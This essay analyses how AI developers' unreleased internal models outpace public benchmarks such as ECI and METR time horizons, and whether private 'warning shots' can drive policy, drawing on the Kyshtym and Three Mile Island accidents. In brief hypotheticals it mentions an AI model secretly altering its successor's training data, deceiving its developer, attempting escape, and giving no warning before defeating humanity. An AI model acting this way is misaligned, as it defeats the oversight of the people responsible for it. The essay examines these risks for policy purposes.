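If OpenAI sells a model as capable as one Anthropic is holding back, outsiders can learn much of what Anthropic's model could do by using OpenAI's. The gap that matters most for public awareness is therefore the one between the best internal model and the best public model across all companies. Calculating it would require scores for every leading developer's internal models on the same index.

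### What could widen or narrow the gap

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow, partly because faster progress turns the same delay into a bigger difference in ability, as in the arithmetic above. He suspects the delay will also lengthen, because releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. The company has to build interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and involve its lawyers and communications staff. It also has to train the model in things customers want, such as designing slides, which a model doing AI research doesn't need.

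Safeguards against misuse add to the work before release, and in 2026 they were the clearest cause of actual delays. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest models can be released at all. AI Futures Project points out that laws can also delay release. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model to the public. Making developers liable for serious harm could also delay release without limiting internal use, since a model that only employees use does not directly harm customers.

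Release also helps rivals, who can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. AI Futures Project, which favors a small gap, thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A developer can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do.

Patel's other two reasons concern the future. AI may be able to take over some office jobs completely within a year or two. If each release then puts another group of people out of work, companies may fear a backlash from the public or the government, which they would avoid by using the same model privately. Sales would also matter less, because the first company to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could expect to earn much more from it than from a few extra months of selling today's models.

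For now, sales pay for research. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how revenue buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. Earlier in 2026, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If that growth depended entirely on getting new models to customers, delaying every release by three months would set revenue back three months, leaving a company that grows tenfold a year with about 44% less. The actual loss would be smaller because customers would keep buying the current model, but it could still be large for a company that needs the money for chips.

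Investors also push for release insofar as they want revenue, although a company can show them a private model in confidence. The effect of recruitment is harder to judge. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in such practices when candidates turned those companies down. Openness about internal models could attract candidates, but so could withholding a dangerous one. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If that is right, commercial pressure does not always determine decisions, even at the company whose sales were growing fastest.

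Competition is the strongest pressure on companies to release their models, but a company can keep its customers by offering a model about as good as its rivals' rather than its best. Anthropic had both Mythos 5 and Model 2, but sold access to only one and kept the other for itself. If every leading developer held back its best model, none would lose customers by doing so. Patel's forecast is therefore most plausible for a company with a comfortable lead, which can stay ahead in the market with its second-best model. A company that is falling behind has more reason to release its best model.

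## What outside tracking of AI progress misses

People outside AI companies judge the pace of AI progress mainly by two public measures: Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Most of them would expect a sudden speedup to show up there first. But both measures cover almost entirely released models and date each one by its release, so they show the frontier as it was weeks or months ago. This delay does little harm if it stays constant, but if it changes, progress can look slower or faster than it is.

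### How the two measures work

ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on an easier one. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power, then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's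 time horizon when the index was new.

A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter Epoch AI's index. Epoch collects these scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. An unreleased model can therefore appear in the index, but only if its developer publishes enough results. Epoch has scored several models it labels "unreleased", including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, all from 2021 and 2022.

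According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

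METR's policy is to publish a time-horizon estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the result. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases because it lacks staff. In its May 2026 update, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without an estimate. It tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

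### What a changing delay does to the trend

Let *c*(*t*) be the capability of the best model anywhere at time *t*, and let *L*(*t*) be the lag before the public gets a model that good. The best public capability is then

*p*(*t*) = *c*(*t* − *L*(*t*)),

and its rate of increase is

*p*′(*t*) = *c*′(*t* − *L*(*t*)) · (1 − *L*′(*t*)).

Here *c*′ is the true rate of progress at the earlier moment, and *L*′ is how fast the lag is growing. If the lag is constant, *L*′ is zero, and outsiders see too low a level but the right slope while progress is steady. If the lag is growing, they see too shallow a slope.

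Suppose that true progress runs at a steady 14 points a year, Epoch's figure for the frontier since September 2024, and that public models go from one month behind the best internal models to four months behind over a year. Outsiders would then see only nine months of progress that year. The public index would rise by 10.5 points (14 × 0.75) and end about 4.7 points below the best internal model (14 × 4/12). An analyst who trusted the index would wrongly report that AI progress had slowed by a quarter.

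| True rate (points a year) | Lag at start and end of year | Rate outsiders see | Shortfall at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 months, 3 months | 14 | 3.5 points |
| 14 | 1 month, 4 months | 10.5 | 4.7 points |
| 14 | 4 months, 1 month | 17.5 | 1.2 points |
| 28 | 1 month, 7 months | 14 | 16.3 points |

A shrinking lag, as when a developer clears a backlog of unreleased models, instead makes progress look faster than it is. In the last case in the table, the true rate of progress doubles, but the public index still rises at 14 points a year. In general, a *k*-fold acceleration leaves the visible slope unchanged if the lag grows by 1 − 1/*k* months every month, or half a month for a doubling. No company could keep that up for long without people wondering where its new models were. But it could happen without anyone planning it, because a discovery that speeds up research may also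 produce a model too dangerous to release quickly. The faster progress and the growing lag would then arrive together and partly cancel out in the public data.

Even with a constant lag, an acceleration takes time to appear in public scores. Suppose the lag is three months and the true rate of progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on January 1. The public index stays on its old trend until April, by which time its gap from the true frontier has grown from 3.5 points to 7. Public scores then rise above the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, extends about three points either side of its score of 162.5. With that much uncertainty, it would take nearly three more months for a single model to score clearly above the trend. Several models released close together would shorten the wait. Still, outsiders might not be confident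 until midsummer, and the true frontier would have moved 14 points by then, which used to take a year.

Companies release models in separate steps and with different lags, but the formula treats releases as a smooth flow. So it is better for working out the direction of an error than its exact size.

The most recent acceleration in AI progress was hard to date and measure even though it happened in full public view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one use of the method. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon shows a 40% speedup in October 2024. The two measures differ by six months on the date and by a factor of more than two on the size. Epoch's analysis also included models from as late as December 2025, about 20 months after the break it identified.

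### When the tests are too easy

Outside tracking would still contain some errors even if companies released every model on the day they finished it. The ECI formula shows how a benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between good models. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so models with capabilities of 145 and 150 should score 48% and 72% on it. Models with capabilities of 170 and 175 are also five points apart, but their expected scores are 99.4% and 99.8%. Errors in the questions can easily hide a gap that small. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the standard general-knowledge benchmark, contain mistakes, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

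METR's measure fails in a different way. It becomes extremely uncertain when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, because too few unsolved tasks remain to show where the model's ability ends. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could shift the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The longest took people about 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them. A single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 and require a qualified programmer who was available for a month.

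The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of an apparent speedup or slowdown in AI progress may come from where a model is on this scale.

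METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ. A constant lag also distorts the level of the trend more than its slope.

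ECI scores can also change after publication, because Epoch fits all its data jointly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one of Epoch's tables and 153.1 in a later one. At 14 points a year, that revision equals more than three weeks of progress.

Safeguards also distort public test scores, and better tests would not fix this. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, so the public version of a model can score lower than the unrestricted version its developer's staff use, in the fields where people most want a warning. Epoch also acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score. Mowshowitz suspected this had happened to Model 2 on Anthropic's index.

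Public scores can also be too high, because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks and report only their best results. Epoch's own tests and its use of independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective reporting but do little about optimization for benchmarks.

### Mythos Preview: six months of progress in two, or none to spare

Outsiders could observe these problems with Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic published a score for the model while withholding it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6, released on February 5, scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scored roughly 161. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

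Anthropic's own trend lines leave the size of the change very uncertain. The rate rises by a factor of 1.86, to 28.8 points a year, if the new trend begins with Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on the last jump, and it implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, more than the eight shown on the chart.

Anthropic also made a mistake in the first chart. Two models were named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong one, as AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Anthropic corrected this in its report on Opus 4.7. The mistake matters when converting Anthropic's points to Epoch's, but it cannot have produced the jump, because rescaling a chart stretches the old trend and the jump by the same factor. In *Are the last 3 months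 the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used the corrected version and still found about six months of progress in two months.

The same model looked ordinary on Epoch's scale. Epoch had not published an official score, so the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures, with Claude's help, and got about 161, which is on trend. Forecasting AI Futures noted that the score for at least one older model in Naam's graph did not match its public score. But his conclusion is reasonably consistent with Epoch's own table. GPT-5.4 Pro had 158.6 points on March 5, and a month of progress at 14 points a year would bring the frontier to 159.8 by the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Naam's estimate is about one point higher, well within the margin of error.

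A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that the two readings use the same data. Anthropic's index compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the conversion compares it with the best model from any company. Anthropic had been behind in November 2025, when its Opus 4.5 scored three points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. A company that catches up improves a lot on its own earlier models without moving the industry's frontier much, so both readings can be right.

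Catching up probably explains much of the disagreement, but the two indices may also measure somewhat different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend on a separate index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The model's cybersecurity ability, which led Anthropic to withhold it, was therefore far above expectations, although its estimated general capability was not.

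Epoch's table has no entry for Mythos Preview. Its top model changes from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 when OpenAI released it on April 23. Anthropic's staff had been using an early Mythos Preview since February 24, when the best public model scored 156.2. If the estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is right, and the early version was about as good as the later one, they had a lead of nearly five points that public models took two months to close. Someone who followed only Epoch's index would have seen no sign of that lead.

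Todd suggested that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability might settle the matter. Anthropic's index had closely tracked METR's horizons for earlier models, and AB Statistical Consulting used that relationship to predict horizons of 5.5 hours at 80% and 40.3 hours at 50%. Forecasting AI Futures used a cruder conversion and estimated 87 hours at 50%. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on May 8 but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It could not use its tasks to distinguish a 40-hour horizon from an 87-hour one, though the longer horizon would be a much larger advance. The 80% figure was within the measurable range.

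Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the old trend, and Forecasting AI Futures judged that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Todd favored two similar explanations, either a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. Both readings were sensible given the public evidence. In November, however, METR concluded from internal scores that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well.

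METR's estimate surprised forecasters who knew the public data thoroughly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. METR's estimate has a wide range, so the size of the surprise is uncertain, and a model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Even so, the most important new evidence came from inside a company, and after seeing it, all the forecasters in the group expected AI to be able to automate AI research in 2027.

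### Other signs of the hidden frontier

Developers sometimes reveal what an unreleased model can do by publishing something it has done. One example is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so a proof is much harder to dismiss than a benchmark score in a company's report. This one is strong evidence that unreleased models have reached at least that level in mathematics.

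When a company announces that its AI model has proved a famous theorem, outsiders get good evidence of rapid progress but poor evidence about the particular dangers that a warning sign should reveal. The proof shows little about how reliably the model works, because a company that tried 500 famous problems and solved one could make the same announcement as a company that tried only one. Outsiders also can't tell from the proof when the model first became capable of it, or whether the model is any better at tasks where answers are harder to check, such as choosing a research project. And companies have good reason to publicize a theorem but very little reason to publicize a new way of breaking into banks.

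Outsiders can sometimes measure the effects of a model they cannot use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find such flaws since the spring. But the increase came two months after Anthropic had announced the model's hacking ability, and Claude Fable 5, which was on sale for most of June, may also have contributed. If a model were used only inside its developer, outsiders would see no such increase unless the developer reported the flaws it found.

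Financial data are harder to manipulate, which is why Todd calls revenue a favorite benchmark. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But customers pay for models they can use, so revenue provides almost no information about more advanced models that developers keep internal.

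The price of computing power is more promising, because a developer running private models needs the same chips as everyone else. Todd noted that this price had been falling about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months. Heavy internal use could push it up, but so could the popularity of coding assistants, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible. Figures for chips and data centers have a similar weakness, because they can be used to estimate the most a company could be doing but not what it is doing. They could also miss the software-only acceleration that Stix and colleagues described.

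METR's November 2026 update addresses the shortage of difficult tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgment lagged behind. The models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

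This is some reassurance about internal models, since one that is a few months ahead probably shares many weaknesses with related public models. Results from public models will describe internal ones fairly well if judgment improves slowly, but they will be out of date if a developer has just found a way to train it, and the update could not show that. METR had examined Anthropic's internal progress two weeks earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders got mostly conclusions about the internal models rather than the detailed results they had for public ones.

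Benchmark trends may exaggerate how much work AI can do inside companies, judging by the companies' own figures on internal use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for real internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Real research is messier than a benchmark task, so a shorter horizon is expected, and it could rise slowly even if raw ability were rising fast. But an outsider who corrects a public index only for the release lag could overestimate how much work the hidden models can do.

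## Warning shots: how they are meant to change policy and why they need publicity

Even a public index that tracked AI progress perfectly might change nothing, because people can watch progress for years without acting. Those who put their hopes in a warning shot expect a single event to prompt action. Until then, experts are warning of a danger that nobody else has experienced, and politicians have more urgent things to do. Once an event makes the danger real to politicians, they will consider measures that looked hopeless before, at least for a few months. The measures that pass are mostly ones that somebody had already drafted.

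### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists developed this account long before anyone applied it to AI. John Kingdon set out a version in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. With AI, the problem might be models that break into computers, and the solution might be a licensing bill that a senator's staff wrote three years earlier. The political conditions include which party controls Congress and what its members think voters want. A law becomes possible when all three come together, during what Kingdon called a policy window.

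Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that somebody may have to work out the solution before anyone important is interested, because attention often moves to another problem before there is time to design a solution. Most of the many opportunities to change policy pass before anyone can use them.

Statistics such as benchmark scores can open a policy window, but Kingdon thought they often need help from a crisis or disaster, which he called a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined the term more strictly in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to COVID-19. Under this definition, the event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must fall on an identifiable place or group, and the event must be "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously".

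An incident that only a developer's staff see does not meet the last condition. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland describes focusing events as forcing their way onto the agenda, often to the dismay of people who would rather keep the dispute small. When officials, reporters and the public all learn of an oil spill on the same morning, the oil company has no time to prepare its account. But an AI developer that finds a problem internally may have weeks to fix it, and can then announce the problem and the fix together.

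Kingdon's original definition of a focusing event was broader and included a policymaker's personal experience. A senator who watched an unreleased model take over a test network would have such an experience even if the public never heard about it. Birkland proposes dropping personal experience from the definition because it has no clear time and place and works differently from a disaster. Dropping it is reasonable for the study of disasters, but personal experience may be the best way for a secret AI warning to reach politics.

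Some focusing events do work as the theory of change requires. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that one-off events seldom open a window for policy change, and that it opens as people accumulate experience of a problem. If so, secrecy about minor AI incidents does more harm than it seems to, because even incidents that would not have produced a law on their own would have added to that experience.

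The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how much it helps to have proposals ready. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act about six weeks later, and according to Birkland, the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, too late for its findings to shape the law.

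*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system for handling AI incidents, modeled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. AI companies would decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one happened. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen defenses against the next one. Such a system could deal with incidents the public never heard about, but legislators might not create it without a public incident.

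### The conditions for an effective shot

An event can do enormous damage and still fail as a warning, for instance because nobody can tell that AI caused it. People who work on AI governance have tried to list what an effective warning shot needs. The table lists eight conditions and shows whether each can hold when only a developer's staff see the event.

| Condition | What it requires | If only insiders see the event |
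|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a fair chance of happening | Holds. Internal models are stronger and have more permissions |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Holds, and insiders see it sooner |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Partly. Witnesses may be shocked, but everyone else gets a summary |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a moment | Partly. Staff may watch the behavior grow from one snapshot to the next |
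| Unexpected | It goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | Weak for staff, stronger for an official who sees it without preparation |
| Attributable | People accept that AI caused it | Holds inside, where the logs are, but outsiders must take the company's word |
| Provokes backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Rarely, since insiders' jobs depend on that development |
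| Response ready | A workable policy exists, and people are promoting it | Only for steps that the company or an agency can take alone |

A warning shot that stays secret can still meet most of the conditions that concern the event itself, but few of those that concern its audience. Attributing the event to AI could even be easier inside a company, because a developer investigating its own model can check the logs. If a terrorist made a virus with a chatbot's help, epidemiologists might never discover that AI had played a part.

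Backlash is the hardest condition to meet when only a developer's employees see the warning shot. They may be badly frightened and still conclude that their company should reach the next stage first because it is more careful than its rivals.

### Who has to be convinced

Specialists and politicians find different things alarming. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Security experts were impressed, but power returned within hours and the attack made little impression on anyone else. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was less technically remarkable, since the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company shut the pipeline down, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House got involved.

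An AI engineer might be very worried by a model that quietly altered its successor's training data, but a legislator could mistake this for a software bug. The legislator would be alarmed by a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, which the engineer might see as a known fault with a partial fix. Internal deployment is likely to produce more of the warnings that worry engineers, because staff mostly use the models for code and research. Even if a company published everything, someone politicians trust would have to explain why a log entry mattered.

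The number of people a warning must convince depends on its purpose. A few executives can hold back a model, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. A few officials can use powers the government already has, as with the export controls on Claude Fable. A new law needs a majority of legislators, who must find time for it and answer to voters, so it is much harder to pass without public concern. An international agreement also requires foreign governments to believe the evidence. If American officials saw a secret demonstration, Chinese officials would have little reason to restrain their own companies because of it, and might suspect a trick.

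Convincing executives may not slow the race between companies at all, according to a game-theoretic argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its model, the winner of the race takes nearly everything, and a disaster costs every company the same amount, *D*, whoever causes it. A simplified version shows why a warning shot might then have no effect. Let *s* be a company's estimate of the chance that its own AI would be safe, and *r* its estimate for its rival's. It expects to lose (1 − *s*)*D* through disaster if it wins the race and (1 − *r*)*D* if the rival does. Concern about disaster therefore adds

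(1 − *r*)*D* − (1 − *s*)*D* = (*s* − *r*)*D*

to its reasons for winning. If the company thinks both are equally safe, this is zero, and a warning shot that makes *D* look ten times larger doesn't change its incentive to race. If it puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the term is 0.1*D*. Raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 then raises the term from 10 to 100, so the warning makes the company race harder.

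In this model, a warning shot slows the race only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause. Executives who learn of a danger privately can't change them. The assumption that a disaster would hurt all developers equally is questionable. A company whose AI caused a disaster would probably face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals did not, so it has a reason for caution even without a new law.

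### Kyshtym and Three Mile Island

Two nuclear accidents show what can happen when a government hides a warning and when the public hears one at once. On September 29, 1957, the cooling failed unnoticed in a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. According to Thomas Rabl's account for the Environment & Society Portal, the waste heated to 350 degrees Celsius and exploded, bursting the tank's 160-ton concrete cover. Some 20 million curies of radioactive material settled over 20,000 square kilometers, where 270,000 people lived. The regional press speculated that the strange colors in the sky were polar lights. The authorities evacuated more than 11,000 of these residents and demolished over 20 villages without any official explanation.

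The Soviet government first admitted the 1957 accident in June 1989, nearly 32 years later. It attributed the secrecy to the plant's military role and put the release at 2 million curies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. That figure may leave out material that fell close to the tank. Later research supports a larger figure, and *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at about 20 million curies (740 petabecquerels).

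At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor began losing cooling water through a stuck valve at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so staff cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. Around 2 million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. Studies detected no health effects.

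Chernobyl exposed nearby residents to far more radiation than Three Mile Island did. Residents whom the Soviet authorities moved from the worst-hit villages within ten days had received an estimated 650 to 1,300 milligrays of external radiation. No one at the boundary of Three Mile Island could have received as much as 100 millirem, or about 1 milligray.

The much smaller accident changed American regulation extensively. The NRC required plants to report significant events immediately and staffed an operations center around the clock. It also expanded a new inspection program until at least two inspectors lived near every plant and worked there full time. Operators received better training, and the industry set up an institute to police itself. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other event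 in history. The agency is describing its own reforms, but they are specific enough for outsiders to check.

Soviet and US government secrecy also deprived Americans of a warning about similar waste stored at Hanford, the US plutonium site in Washington State. Rabl writes that the CIA clearly understood the accident by 1960 and kept it quiet, partly to avoid questions about Hanford. In October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, a memo titled *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* advised the CIA's director against releasing an unclassified account because the agency could be drawn into the debate over nuclear safety and waste.

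The same memo called an explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible", although that is what had happened, so the CIA evidently did not clearly understand the accident. American scientists also dismissed Zhores Medvedev, the exiled Soviet biochemist who had revealed the accident in 1976. One reviewer thought a series of minor incidents, embellished by rumor, was more likely. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) reports that Soviet files later showed Medvedev had been much closer to the truth. Insiders may therefore see a warning sign early and still misread it for decades if nobody with better evidence can challenge them.

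Lippman (1990) reported in *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* that Energy Department officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that tanks at Hanford could explode, but had not told their superiors or taken corrective action. A 1984 study for the department concluded that nobody knew enough about the tanks to rule out a violent reaction. The department did not release the study until the summer of 1989, around the time of the Soviet admission.

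By December, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989) was using the Soviet accident to argue that American tanks were unsafe. Senate hearings followed, and Hanford's manager resigned. *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that an explosion would be worse than the department had publicly estimated. Legislation in 1990 required a watch list of tanks at risk of hydrogen explosions, according to *Hanford*, a page on Senator Ron Wyden's website.

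It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the Soviet admission, the release of the 1984 study or the end of the Cold War. Some of the danger had not been secret, but senators and newspapers did not take an interest until 1989. A contractor's executive told Lippman that safety reports had mentioned the hydrogen for years, and that it "wasn't a high priority" because it was so well known.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

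Comparing Kyshtym with Three Mile Island makes the case for publicity look stronger than it is, because the accidents differed in much more than secrecy. Kyshtym happened at a military plant in a dictatorship, and Three Mile Island at a commercial plant in a democracy that already had a nuclear regulator. The Soviet government might have changed little even if everyone had known about Kyshtym.

American opinion had also turned against nuclear power before 1979. Birkland cites research describing the country's civilian nuclear program as practically dead by 1974, and notes that the industry presented Three Mile Island as proof that its safety systems worked. The accident therefore sped up a change that had already begun, and a regulator was in place to carry it out, whereas AI has no regulator with inspectors based near every data center.

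Kyshtym was also harder to hide than an AI incident would be. Villagers saw the sky change color and bulldozers arrive, and American spy planes photographed the area. A model that deceives its developer may leave evidence only on the developer's servers. But AI companies choose to publish a good deal, including the 200-page report on Mythos Preview, while Soviet officials released nothing comparable.

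Engineers could work out what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island and change the equipment and training. The essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point with Apollo 1, whose crew died when the spacecraft caught fire in 1967. NASA traced the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. After a warning shot, everybody could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still not know which rule would have prevented the accident.

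### Reasons to doubt that warnings work

Many public disasters lead to no reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with how much each country's disaster policy improved over the following four years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved no more than others, and if anything slightly less. Governments rated their own progress, which makes the data less reliable, and floods are a far more familiar problem than AI. Still, these disasters were public knowledge, so publicity alone did not ensure reform.

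Lawmakers sometimes respond to a shocking event with only the measures that are easiest to pass. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Birkland found that Congress eventually settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention, which were within its power to legislate.

COVID-19 is a discouraging case for AI because gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. Experts had warned for years about this research and about laboratory leaks, and banning the riskiest experiments would have required little sacrifice. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough for a ban. It also predicts that people will get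 used to small AI incidents, so that a model's next, slightly more competent attempt to escape won't be news.

A warning can also push policy the wrong way. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Five days after the explosion at Kyshtym, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch alarmed the American public, and the government sped up its own rocket and science programs in response. A frightening Chinese model might likewise lead the American government to speed up AI development.

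The essay's most pessimistic claim is that an AI capable of defeating humanity would give no warning, because it would not make a clumsy first attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any warning shot would come from a weaker system, and developers could blame the accident on that weakness and promise that a smarter model would behave better.

If these doubts are right, secrecy does less harm than the argument about lost warnings implies. Suppose, for illustration, that a public warning shot has a 10% chance of producing a good law and a private one has a 4% chance. Secrecy then lowers the chance of a good law by six percentage points. If the skeptics are right and a public warning shot has only a 5% chance, secrecy lowers it by one point. If public alarm produces harmful laws often enough, secrecy could even be an advantage.

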